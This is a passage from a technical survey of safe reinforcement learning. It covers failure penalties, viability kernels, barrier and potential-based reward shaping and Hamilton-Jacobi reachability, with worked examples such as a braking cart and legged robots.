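A failure penalty must be larger when failure is uncertain, even if failure would be immediate. If a shortcut gains 1 point and leads to failure with probability q, a penalty of p deters the agent only if pq is greater than 1. A risk of one in a thousand therefore requires a penalty above 1,000. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest nonzero risk, so a finite penalty can still be enough. If the agent can make the risk as small as it likes, for instance by choosing how close to pass a person, no finite penalty rules out every risky choice.

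Massiani and colleagues expect their result to carry over if the kernel includes only states from which some policy avoids failure whatever the disturbance. They have not proved this, and such a kernel may be empty. For example, no policy can guarantee that a drone avoids failure in wind if the gusts have no upper limit. Every policy then carries some risk, and the penalty only sets the trade-off between risk and reward.

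A larger penalty can then make the result worse. Suppose one policy has a return of 50 and a discounted risk of 0.01, and another has a return of 10 and a risk of 0.001. The agent switches from the first policy to the second when the penalty exceeds about 4,400. If the designer was willing to accept a risk of 0.01, the larger penalty lowers the return by 40 points for a reduction in risk that the designer didn't need. Massiani and colleagues recommend an explicit limit on the risk for such systems.

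A weaker definition of viability avoids the empty kernel. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a state as unviable if the agent has a high probability of failing within a fixed number of steps T, whatever it does. If "high" means at least 90%, a failure penalty p lowers the value of such states by at least 0.9pγᵀ. But viable states now carry some risk too, so the penalty also lowers their value. It can make every unviable state worth less than every viable one only if the discounted risk in the viable states is smaller than 0.9γᵀ, and even then it may change which sufficiently safe policy is best.

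Some systems also have no limit N on the time to failure. For example, a motor that balances a pencil on its tip can pull the pencil back only up to a critical tilt. Beyond that tilt the pencil falls, and the closer it starts to the critical tilt, the longer it takes to fall, so this time has no upper bound. The discounted penalty therefore approaches zero near the edge of the kernel, and the values of viable and unviable states meet there, without the gap that the proof requires.

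Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that models with smoothly varying dynamics often predict such endless delays, but reply that real systems do not behave this way. A standard model of walking predicts falls that take infinitely many steps, but calculations and observations suggest that a walker who can avoid falling at all can stop within two steps. A model of honeybee landing implies that landing takes forever, but real bees land because their extended legs reach the surface first. These two examples make the assumption plausible for some systems but do not establish it for others.

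They also state that in continuous time the proof requires dynamics that are not smooth in this sense. The cart and the wall appear to be an exception. Even if the cart can reverse smoothly, once it is too close to the wall to stop from speed v, it hits the wall within v/b seconds, where b is its maximum braking deceleration. If v is 10 m/s and b is 2 m/s², it hits the wall within 5 seconds, so N exists.

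Dividing the states into a finite grid, as in the satellite model, guarantees an N for any system. But for the pencil, a finer grid includes states closer to the critical tilt, from which the pencil takes longer to fail, so the required penalty depends on the grid as well as the pencil.

### Whether a larger penalty does harm

The theorem sets no upper limit on the penalty. Penalties of a thousand and a million have the same optimal policies if both exceed p*. In the same paper, however, Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty may lead to poor exploration or make the problem ill-conditioned, so that small numerical errors have large effects. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers the exact solution but not how an algorithm finds it. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

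For the cart at γ = 0.9, a penalty of 9.9 million makes the conditioning very bad, because the values of states just in front of the wall are close to −9.9 million. At that size, the single-precision numbers common in machine learning can represent only whole numbers, so they cannot represent a difference of less than a point between two actions there. But if the penalty is barely above p*, the gap in value between viable and unviable states is almost zero, and a small estimation error can reverse their order. An algorithm that works with estimates therefore needs some margin above p*, but not an enormous one. Augmented Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty step by step during the optimisation to keep it small but sufficient.

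Neural networks cause a further problem because they compute the values of all states from the same parameters. The proof treats each state's value as a separate number, so a very low value for a crash has no effect on a viable state nearby. In a neural network, pushing the estimate for a crash down to −1,000 may also lower the estimates for safe states near the wall, and the agent may then avoid places where it could have worked safely. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis does not hold in this case and leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety. The penalty is also no longer exact if the agent earns a reward for random action choices, although they prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that a finite penalty still makes the agent's most likely action the right one.

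### Estimating the penalty during training

A designer who cannot calculate p* might let the agent estimate a suitable penalty as it learns. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *ROSARL* ("Reward-Only Safe Reinforcement Learning"). They look for the Minmax penalty, the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy safe for any task reward. They call a policy safe if it reaches unsafe states with the lowest possible probability. This definition also covers random systems in which no policy is free of risk, but it means that lowering risk always takes priority over the task.

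Their analysis uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D measures how many steps a run can take, on average, before it ends. The controllability C measures the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of failure. An unsafe policy can gain at most D times the reward range over a safer one, and it raises the probability of failure by at least C. A penalty larger than

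(r_max − r_min) · D/C

therefore outweighs any gain. With rewards between 0 and 1, D = 50 and C = 0.1, this is 500. The fraction has the same form as the rule for the risky shortcut, a possible gain divided by an added risk. It grows in proportion to the length of a run and not exponentially, because the argument does not rely on a discounted penalty.

D and C only give bounds on the Minmax penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for all large problems. Their practical method therefore uses the agent's own value estimates. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest form of the method in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*. The agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty for an unsafe transition.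 This works with any standard learning algorithm and adds no settings for the designer to tune.

This rule may work poorly for the delayed failure in the table. At γ = 0.9 and with 50 steps until failure, the highest value is about 10 and the lowest is initially 0, so the first penalty is about 10, far below the 1,930 required. Once the agent has learned that a state just before failure is worth −10, the difference becomes 20, and the next round raises it to 30. The penalty would keep rising as long as the agent keeps visiting such states and updating their values. It may become large enough, but only after the agent has failed repeatedly, and the rule does not stop the penalty at the smallest sufficient size.

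Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world with lava next to the starting square, and varied how often a random move replaced the agent's own. Without random moves, a relatively small learned penalty was enough, and the agent took the short route to its goal. As random moves became more frequent, the penalty grew and the agent learned to take the longer, safer route. It still failed more often than it did without random moves, because a single one near the start could put it in the lava.

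They also tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, with each run ending at the first contact. Agents trained with a standard algorithm or either of two constrained algorithms with a cost limit of zero earned high returns but often hit the hazards. The learned penalty made contacts much rarer but lowered the return. In the original version of this task, the robot continues after a contact and can incur the penalty many times in one run. The agent trained with the learned penalty still touched fewer hazards than the others in that version, but it struggled to reach the goal while avoiding them.

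## Smooth penalties and barrier functions of the state

A failure penalty is zero until the agent fails, so passing one centimetre from a wall incurs the same penalty as passing ten metres from it. A smooth penalty changes with distance, so a learning algorithm can follow its slope away from the wall. The steepness of this slope near the limit determines whether the agent stops at the limit, short of it or beyond it.

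### Where each shape makes the agent stop

Let d be the distance to a limit, positive on the allowed side and negative beyond it. The table lists four smooth terms and an indicator, each subtracted from the reward. Here η is the weight of a barrier, not a cost limit, and δ is a small distance, not a probability.

| Term | Value | Slope near the limit | Lowest point of d + term |
|---|---|---|---|
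| Quadratic penalty | (k/2)d² for d < 0, otherwise 0 | k times the overshoot, so zero at the limit | d = −1/k |
| Linear (hinge) penalty | −kd for d < 0, otherwise 0 | k just beyond the limit, zero inside | d = 0 if k > 1 |
| Logarithmic barrier | −η ln d for d > 0, otherwise infinite | η/d, which grows without bound | d = η |
| Relaxed barrier | −η ln d for d > δ, a parabola for d ≤ δ | η/δ at d = δ, rising to 2η/δ at the limit | d = η if η ≥ δ, otherwise 2δ − δ²/η |
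| Indicator | p for d < 0, otherwise 0 | none | d = 0 if the possible gain beyond the limit is below p |

The parabola in the relaxed barrier is η[(d − 2δ)²/(2δ²) − ½ − ln δ], which has the same value, slope and curvature as the logarithm at d = δ.

The last column gives each term's solution to a simple problem, minimizing d subject to d ≥ 0, whose exact solution is d = 0. Each term replaces the constraint, and the agent stops where the term's slope cancels the slope of the task objective, which is 1 everywhere. For the logarithmic barrier, 1 − η/d = 0, so the agent stops at d = η, which is too cautious. For the quadratic penalty, 1 + kd = 0, so the agent stops at d = −1/k, a small violation. Neither term lets the agent stop exactly at the limit, because the barrier's slope becomes infinite as d approaches 0, while the quadratic penalty's slope is zero there.

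The linear penalty can be exact because its slope jumps from 0 to k at the limit. If k is greater than 1, each step beyond the limit adds more penalty than reward, so the agent stays within it. If k is less than 1, the agent goes as far beyond the limit as it can. The indicator penalty stays the same however far the agent goes past the limit, so a penalty of 9 won't stop an agent that can gain 10 points by crossing. Ending the run at failure caps this gain, which is why a finite failure penalty can be enough.

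A designer can shrink the errors of the barrier and the quadratic penalty but not remove them. With the barrier at η = 0.01, the agent stops 0.01 short of the limit, and with the quadratic penalty at k = 100, it stops 0.01 beyond. The curvature at both stopping points is 100, so gradient descent needs a step size below 2/100, because larger steps overshoot and diverge. Reducing the error further raises the curvature and requires even smaller steps, which makes the problem harder to solve numerically.

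The relaxed barrier exists because a plain logarithm has no usable value beyond the limit, and an untrained agent crosses limits constantly. *Feedback MPC for Torque-Controlled Legged Robots* (2019) gives a second reason: the parabola caps the curvature, which keeps the calculation well conditioned. The drawback is that the agent may now stop beyond the limit as well as inside it. With η = 0.1, it stops 0.1 inside the limit if δ is 0.05, exactly on it if δ is 0.2, and 0.8 beyond it if δ is 0.4.

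If the designer shrinks the weight η and δ together, the barrier approaches an indicator with an infinite penalty. For example, if η = σ and δ = σ², then as σ falls, the term goes to zero inside the limit while its slope at the limit, 2/σ, grows without bound. Agnihotri (2025) plots this convergence for σ from 1 down to 0.01 in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*.

Quadratic and linear penalties are zero until the agent crosses a limit. If that limit is the edge of the failure set and the run ends there, the penalties never take effect. Designers therefore set the limit earlier, so that a violation smaller than the margin does no harm. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) combines a linear penalty with a fixed penalty for failure. A simulated humanoid loses reward in proportion to the torque it uses beyond a set multiple of the maximum,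 and it loses 100 when it tilts too far, moves too fast or hits itself, any of which ends the run.

### What the distance has to measure

In the small problem, the distance d describes the whole state, but a moving cart's state also includes its speed. With maximum braking b = 2 m/s², a cart 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s can no longer stop in time, while one 10 m away at 4 m/s still can. A logarithmic barrier on distance gives the first cart a penalty of −3.0η and the second −2.3η, so the cart that can't stop gets the better reward. A quadratic or linear penalty on distance also gives that cart the better reward if the limit lies more than 10 m from the wall, and gives both carts zero if the limit is closer.

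Both values are negative, so the barrier acts as a bonus. Beyond 1 m from the wall, −η ln d keeps falling as d grows, and an agent could keep gaining reward by driving away. *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with a recentred barrier. It subtracts the barrier's value and slope at a chosen point well inside the allowed set, so the penalty is zero there and rises in every direction. Recentring removes the bonus, but it does not correct the ranking of the two carts.

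The agent's return adds up all later penalties, so the doomed cart is eventually penalised for its position, but the total is surprisingly small. Suppose the barrier penalty accumulates continuously and the cart covers its last metre at about 4.6 m/s. The area under −ln d between 0 and 1 is exactly 1, so the cart's total penalty over that metre is η/4.6, or about 0.22η. A cart parked half a metre from the wall accumulates 0.69η every second, so its total exceeds that of the crashed cart after about a third of a second. In optimisation, an infinite value at the limit keeps the search from crossing it, but a reward penalises the agent only for the time it spends near the limit, so a fast enough agent can cross with a small finite penalty. A designer who uses a logarithmic barrier therefore still needs a failure penalty.

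Real agents act in steps, which makes the penalty erratic instead of small. At 40 decisions per second, the same cart moves 11 cm per step. Its last position before the wall may be 10 cm away, with a penalty of 2.3η, or 1 mm away, with a penalty of 6.9η, depending only on how the steps fall. Zhang and colleagues argue that such jumps can make the neural networks' weights diverge during training. Their method also adds the slope of the barrier directly to the agent's action, as a force that pushes the agent away from the limit. Estimating the slope is hard near the limit even when the barrier applies to a policy's expected cost instead of the state. For that case, *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) derives a number of samples that grows with the inverse fourth power of the distance to the limit, so halving the distance multiplies the number by 16.

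To rank the two carts correctly, the barrier must measure how far the agent is from losing its last way to avoid failure, which is the distance to the edge of the viability kernel. For the cart, a suitable quantity is the stopping margin,

m = d − v²/(2b).

The value of m is −5 metres for the doomed cart and +6 metres for the safe one. It stays constant under full braking and shrinks by v metres every second while the cart coasts, so a penalty on m responds immediately to the choice between braking and coasting. The designer has to know b to use this penalty, and too low an estimate makes the agent more cautious than necessary. Even when b is right, the bias from the small problem remains, because a cart parked half a metre from the wall can stay there safely forever but is still penalized at every step.

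A designer who does not know the braking power can include the speed more crudely. Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, choose a function h that is positive inside the limits and negative outside, and they add

ḣ + βh

to the reward, where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and β is a positive gain. The idea comes from control barrier functions. If this sum never falls below zero, h can shrink only as fast as it approaches zero, and the system stays inside the limits.

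For the cart with h = d, the term is βd − v. With β = 0.5, the safe cart correctly scores higher than the doomed one (1 versus 0), but with β = 1 the doomed cart scores higher (10 versus 6). Even β = 0.5 fails at longer distances. A cart 30 m away at 12 m/s gets +3, although it needs 36 m to stop. No choice of β fixes this, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the term is linear in speed and distance.

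### Extra rewards that do not change the best policy

Both smooth penalties and barriers can change which policy is best, as the quadratic penalty and the logarithmic barrier did in the small problem. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of additional reward that never does. The designer chooses a function Φ of the state, called a potential, and at each step adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state and s′ the next one. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents this potential-based shaping as the best-known form of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide learning.

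The proof is short. Over a run of T steps, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})].

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The sum is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so every policy receives the same amount and their ranking does not change.

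If the run ends at step T, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return and depends on the agent's actions. The designer must therefore set Φ to zero at every state where a run truly ends, including those in the failure set. Setting Φ to −100 in the failure set adds −100γᵀ to the return of a policy that fails at step T, which is a failure penalty of 100.

The stopping margin m makes a good potential for the cart. Suppose the cart is 30 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, so that m is 5, with γ = 0.99 and one decision per second. If it brakes fully, m stays at 5 and the shaping term is 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05. If it coasts, m falls to −5 and the term is 0.99 × (−5) − 5 = −9.95. The agent therefore gets a clear signal within one step that coasting was bad, long before the crash. But when the cart hits the wall, the potential goes from −5 back to zero and the agent receives 5 points. Over the whole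 episode, the discounted shaping terms add up to −5, the same total as for a cart that brakes and stands still forever. The shaping term therefore cannot deter an agent that gains by failing, which only a failure penalty or a constraint can do.

An ordinary barrier reward, −η times the barrier at every step, has no such cancellation. A cart that stays half a metre from the wall loses 0.69η at each step, a discounted total of 69η with γ = 0.99, while one that stays a metre away loses nothing. The best policy therefore avoids a loading bay half a metre from the wall unless working there earns at least 69η more in total discounted reward than waiting at one metre.

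The reward of Nilaksh and colleagues lies between these two cases. If Δt is the time between decisions, ḣ is approximately the change in h divided by Δt. Apart from terms that depend on how a run ends, the discounted sum of all these changes equals a constant plus

(1 − γ)/Δt × (h(s₁) + γh(s₂) + γ²h(s₃) + …).

Most of the rate term therefore cancels like a potential, and the rest is a reward for having a high h. At 50 decisions per second with γ = 0.99, the factor (1 − γ)/Δt is 0.5, so with β = 1 the whole term has nearly the same effect on the best policy as a plain reward of 1.5h at each step. The rate mainly adds faster feedback about the direction of movement. The whole term does not force ḣ + βh to stay above zero, because the agent maximises a sum and can offset a negative value at one step with positive values at others. Nilaksh and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee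 safety, during training or afterwards.

Potential-based shaping has helped learning less than its theory might suggest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* compares common shaping rewards for a running humanoid with the same rewards in potential-based form. The potential-based versions sped up learning only marginally, but they were much more robust to changes of scale, which makes them easier to tune. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Intrinsic Motivation (Student Abstract)* (Forbes and Roberts, 2024) extends the guarantee to a wider class of functions and converts curiosity rewards to potential-based form. In a small grid world with a locked door, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a worse policy.

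### Barrier rewards on robots

Nilaksh and colleagues tested two versions of h, each with a lower limit s_min and an upper limit s_max. The quadratic version is a multiple of (s_max − s)(s − s_min), which peaks halfway between the limits. The exponential version is nearly flat between the limits and drops steeply outside them. To balance a pole on a cart, an agent trained with the quadratic barrier needed 59% as much energy as one trained on the ordinary reward, and an agent trained with the exponential barrier needed 79% as much.

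On a simulated humanoid that had to run as fast as possible, the order was reversed. With limits on the joint angles, the agent reached its final speed 1.56 times faster with the exponential barrier than with the ordinary reward, and its effort for the same kinetic energy fell to 49%. With the quadratic barrier, it learned no slower than with the ordinary reward. This pattern fits the bias of a quadratic h, which rewards the middle of the range at every step. The middle is the goal for the pole, which has to stay upright, but a runner has to swing its joints away from the middle.

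Nilaksh and colleagues also trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot in simulation, where the exponential barrier cut energy use to 78% of the baseline. On the real robot, the policy trained with the barrier followed commands without falling. The policy trained without it moved unsteadily and fell, even though it had trained for twice as many episodes. These results measure efficiency and smoothness, not how often a joint exceeded its limits. Some of the advantage may also come from tuning, because they searched for the best barrier parameters and then compared the tuned barrier with a standard reward.

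In *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards*, Kim, Lee and Park (2024) used relaxed barriers for HOUND, a 45 kg four-legged robot. The barriers limited the timing of its steps, the height of its feet and body, the angles and speeds of its joints, and its deviation from the commanded velocity. Every barrier had the same weight, 0.1, and they adjusted only δ, so the formula in the table gives a slope of 0.2/δ at each limit. For foot clearance, with δ = 0.01 m, the penalty at the limit grows by about 0.2 points per centimetre. For joint speed, with δ = 2 rad/s, it grows by 0.1 points per rad/s.

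Where such a barrier is steep, an agent can avoid heavy penalties by ending the episode early, a problem that indicator terms also have. Certain contacts with the ground end the episode, so the agent can make one of them deliberately. Kim and colleagues therefore trained two separate value estimates, one for the barrier rewards and one for the others, and brought both signals to the same scale before combining them. They state that this keeps the agent from choosing to end episodes early, but they did not test a version with a single estimate. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) uses the same barrier and separate value estimates for a one-legged robot that does flips.

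In simulation, HOUND learned to climb steps of gradually increasing height, up to 69 cm. The comparison policy, trained without barriers, got worse as training continued and finally stood still. The real robot climbed a 58 cm step in all five attempts, and its successor HOUND2 climbed a 67 cm step in all five. The comparison policy also lacked the preset stepping rhythm, so the experiment shows the benefit of the whole design rather than of the barrier shape.

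In the one measurement relevant to the barrier's shape, the barrier did not force the time the foot spent on the ground into the middle of the allowed range. When the robot galloped at 1.26 m/s, the barrier allowed 0.29 to 0.43 seconds, and the robot used 0.40, near the top of the range. At 4.67 m/s, the barrier allowed 0.10 to 0.19 seconds, and the robot used 0.11, near the bottom.

### How sensitive the weights are

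*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) classes barrier rewards as a soft mechanism and calls the balance their weights strike between safety and performance brittle. In the small problem, this brittleness arises because the stopping point depends on the scale of the task reward. If the task pulls with a force of g instead of 1, the logarithmic barrier stops the agent at η/g and the quadratic penalty stops it at −g/k. Multiplying the task reward by ten therefore cuts the barrier's safety margin to a tenth and makes the quadratic penalty's violation ten times as large.

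The linear penalty's effect changes more abruptly. With k = 2, it is exact for any pull below 2 but no longer holds the agent above 2. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a linear penalty with a fixed coefficient as its example of plain reward shaping and compares it with methods that adjust the balance between reward and penalty during training.

Kim and colleagues found less sensitivity. Their robot followed its commands about equally well when they halved or doubled every δ. Since the slope at the limit is 2η/δ, halving δ has the same effect there as doubling the weight, so the experiment also tested the weights. But they measured how closely the robot followed its commanded velocity, not how often it broke the limits, and a barrier could fail without affecting that score. They note that much smaller or larger values of δ distort the motion, for example by making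 the robot lift its feet too high. They also rescaled the barrier and task signals to a common size, so changing the scale of the task reward mattered less than it would in an ordinary sum. The evidence therefore supports tolerance to changes in δ within a factor of two, for this robot and with this rescaling.

A designer can also reduce the damage by limiting the slope. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*, apply a logarithmic barrier to a learned estimate of future cost. They continue the logarithm as a straight line and shift it so that the penalty is zero whenever the estimated cost is within its limit. They point out that capping the barrier at some maximum, such as 10, does not work because the capped part is flat, so an agent far beyond the limit has no slope to follow back, just as with an indicator.

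The resulting penalty is closer to a linear penalty than to a barrier. With this setting, its slope is 0.5 just beyond the limit, rises to 2 at an overshoot of 0.75 and stays at 2 after that. An agent that gains less than 0.5 points of return per unit of cost stops at the limit. An agent that gains between 0.5 and 2 points exceeds the limit slightly, and the penalty does not restrain an agent that gains more than 2.

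They compared this method with a fixed penalty of 30 for violating the constraint, and with two methods that adjust the weight of the cost automatically. In a simulated task where a robot must reach a goal among obstacles, their method gave the best combination of return and cost over five training runs. In a walking task with a real four-legged robot, it was the only one whose policy worked outside the simulator. However, the comparison with the fixed penalty does not isolate the effect of the penalty's shape, because the value of 30 came from an earlier paper's tuning and the new method also had a separate estimate of future cost that the fixed penalty lacked.

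### A graded penalty that comes too late

The most direct recent comparison went against the graded penalty. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal in an arena 1.5 m wide with one obstacle. The robot received 10 points at the goal and lost 10 on colliding, but a collision did not end the run. They trained ten agents with each of four methods:

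- With the collision penalty alone, the agents learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle reliably.
- With an additional penalty near the obstacle, which grew with the difference between the agent's action and a safe action from a control barrier function, they also learned neither.
- When the safe action replaced the agent's own near the obstacle, they learned to reach the goal, but drove through the obstacle once this protection was off.
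- When the safe action's share shrank gradually to zero during training, they learned both.

Guerrier and colleagues conclude that reward signals alone hinder learning in this task. The dimensions they list suggest a narrower explanation for the second result. The robot and the obstacle each have a radius of 0.2 m, so they touch when their centres are 0.4 m apart, and the additional penalty starts at roughly 0.45 m. The robot drives at a fixed 0.2 m/s and turns at no more than 0.7 rad/s, which gives it a turning circle with a radius of 0.29 m. If it heads straight for the obstacle, it must start turning when the centres are at least

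√((0.4 + 0.29)² − 0.29²) ≈ 0.62 m

apart. When the penalty sets in, a robot on that course can no longer avoid the collision by steering, and steering is all that the agent controls. The penalty is graded, but on this course it grades states that are already outside the viability kernel.

The published formula for the penalty also has no minus sign, although the text describes it as a penalty. If the code follows the formula, the agents earned reward for departing from the safe action, so their failure is not evidence for or against graded penalties. Even with the right sign, the penalty starts about 17 cm too late for a head-on approach. A fairer test would start the penalty before the robot has to turn, or make it depend on heading as well as distance.

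## Graded risk signals derived from an indicator of failure

The designer of a hand-designed barrier has to supply a measure of danger. A failure indicator can also yield a graded signal, because a learning algorithm estimates the indicator's discounted sum over the future. With deterministic dynamics, this sum is the discounted risk, ρ = γᵀ for a run that fails at step T. It rises from near 0 when failure is far off to 1 at failure.

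The cart that is 20 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s can no longer stop. At 40 decisions per second, it hits the wall after 111 steps of full braking, so its initial risk is 0.33 with γ = 0.99. The risk rises to 0.49 after one second of braking and 0.73 after two. If the cart coasts instead, it crashes after 80 steps, which gives an initial risk of 0.45. Braking therefore has a lower initial risk than coasting, even though it only delays the crash.

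### No warning inside the kernel

The lowest risk that any policy can achieve from a given state is ρ*. From every state in the viability kernel K, some policy never fails, so ρ* is 0 there. Outside K, ρ* equals γᵀ, where T is the longest that any policy can delay failure.

At 10 m/s, a cart 25 m from the wall and a cart 250 m from it both have ρ* = 0, although the nearer one will crash unless it brakes fully at once. If the nearer cart were one centimetre closer, ρ* would jump to 0.14, because full braking could only delay the crash, by 196 steps. With γ = 0.9, the jump would be about one in a billion, too small to show up in a learned estimate.

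In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues consider the extreme case of a failure penalty with no task reward. The optimal value is then −pρ*, any positive penalty p makes the optimal policy safe, and K is the set of states whose value is 0. An exact solution would separate viable from unviable states, but it would not show whether an agent inside K is approaching the edge.

### How noise creates a gradient

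The risk of a policy that makes mistakes is positive inside K as well. Suppose a robot stands i squares from a staircase in a long corridor. Its policy is to move away from the stairs, but exploration makes it step towards them with probability q. Every square is viable, since a robot that never slips never falls. To reach the stairs, the robot has to get one square closer i times over, and each of these stages multiplies the risk by the same factor x. After one step the robot has either completed the stage or needs to complete two, so

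x = γ [ q + (1 − q) x² ], and the risk at i squares is xⁱ.

The table gives this risk for γ = 0.99.

| Chance of a slip per step | 1 square away | 2 squares away | 5 squares away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.013 |

With a noisier policy, the agent is at risk farther from the stairs. An algorithm that evaluates the policy the agent is following, including its random actions, therefore learns a graded risk signal. This signal shrinks if the designer reduces exploration as training goes on. An algorithm that evaluates the best possible policy instead learns the values in the first row of the table.

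When the randomness comes from the environment, no policy can remove it. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a value for this case, φ(s), which is the lowest probability of ever entering the failure set F. It satisfies

φ(s) = max{ 1_F(s), min over policies of E[φ(s′)] },

where E denotes the average over the possible next states. In the corridor with q = 0.1, φ falls by a factor of 9 with each square. The equation has a flaw for learning, though: φ = 1 everywhere also satisfies it, so an algorithm that starts from that estimate never corrects it. Discounting rules out such false solutions.

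### The closest approach to failure

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, replaces the sum over time with the worst moment. Let l(s) be the signed distance to the failure set, positive outside it and negative inside. The reachability value is

V_R(s) = max over policies of [ min over time of l(sₜ) ],

the greatest distance from failure that the agent can guarantee to keep throughout the run. For the cart heading towards the wall, full braking achieves this maximum, and the cart comes to rest at d − v²/(2b). The reachability value is therefore the stopping margin that a designer would otherwise have to work out by hand. The table compares it with the lowest discounted risk for carts moving at 10 m/s. Its negative distances assume a simulation in which the cart can pass through the wall.

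| Distance from the wall (m) | Lowest discounted risk, γ = 0.99 | Reachability value (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 30 | 0 | 5 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.20 | −1 |
| 20 | 0.33 | −5 |
| 10 | 0.63 | −15 |

Both columns identify the same kernel, but only the reachability value varies inside it. This variation depends on both using the signed distance and taking the worst value over time. Ganai and colleagues define their cost as zero wherever there is no violation, so their value is zero throughout K, as it is for an indicator.

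Traditional methods compute the reachability value on a grid, which Ganai and colleagues put at six dimensions or fewer in practical use. Reinforcement learning avoids the grid but needs an update rule. The obvious one, V(s) = min{l(s), max over a of V(s′)}, has false solutions too, since any sufficiently low constant satisfies it. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, use a discounted version:

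V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

Each update multiplies the largest difference between any two estimates by at most γ, so every starting estimate converges to the same solution. Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against analytic and numerical solutions and then applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

However, discounting can give a doomed state a positive value, which makes it look safe. The doomed cart at 20 m should have a value of −5, but with 40 decisions per second and γ = 0.99, the discounted equation gives about +5.9 because it gives too much weight to the distances before the crash. At γ = 0.999 the value is −3.4, which has the right sign. An algorithm can start with a low γ, which makes learning faster, and raise it towards 1. The discounted risk avoids this sign error because γᵀ is positive for every doomed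 state, whatever the discount factor.

Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues gave an earlier discounted form in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. Ganai and colleagues write it as V(s) = max{h(s), γ min over a of V(s′)}, where h is a cost of violation. They point out that this equation is identical to the one from Fisac and colleagues when the cost is an indicator. Both then give 1 in the failure set and γ times the lowest next value elsewhere. This is the discounted risk ρ*, so for an indicator the sum over time equals the value at the worst moment.

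*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a cost whose ordinary sum over time is negative exactly in the states from which the system reaches a given target set. Standard reinforcement learning can then estimate the set of those states without a special update rule.

### The closest approach as a constraint

Subtracting a multiple of the danger from the reward at every step would reintroduce the bias of a barrier, because the agent would lose reward for working near the wall even when it can stop. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* requires the policy's reachability value to be on the safe side of zero in every state where that is possible. Within this constraint, the agent maximises the task reward without a penalty for being close to the boundary. When the policy violates the constraint, the learner can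 still use the gradient of the value to determine which actions to change.

The algorithm trains one network for task return, one for the reachability value and one for a state-dependent weight λ(s). The weight rises wherever the policy still violates the constraint. In unviable states it reaches a preset maximum, so the policy there mainly minimizes the violation.

The first test used a system with a known answer: a point on a line whose position and speed must both stay within 5 units of zero. The point can accelerate or brake at up to 0.5, so it behaves like the cart with a wall at each end. Stopping from speed v takes v² units of distance, so the fastest viable speed at the centre is √5, or about 2.2. The learned safe set closely matched the kernel computed by a numerical solver.

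In the second test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5. Part of the circle lay outside this band, so obeying the limit reduced the return. Across five training runs with the method, the quadrotor learned to stay in the band and follow the circle closely inside it. A constraint based on a hand-designed control barrier function also prevented violations, but it classified any climb or descent as unsafe, so the quadrotor only moved sideways. With reward shaping that used a fixed penalty coefficient, the quadrotor left the band and earned a higher return, though a larger coefficient might have kept it inside.

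On Safety Gym tasks with up to 112 sensor inputs, the method again had the lowest violation rates after training. It had more violations early in training because it explores the edge of the safe set instead of staying well inside it.

### When a value function is a control barrier function

In discrete time, a function h is a control barrier function if it meets two conditions:

- h(s) is negative in every failure state.
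- Wherever h(s) is zero or more, some action leads to h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s), for a fixed α between 0 and 1.

The second condition limits how fast h can shrink, so some sequence of actions keeps h from becoming negative. The cart's stopping margin qualifies, because full braking keeps it constant.

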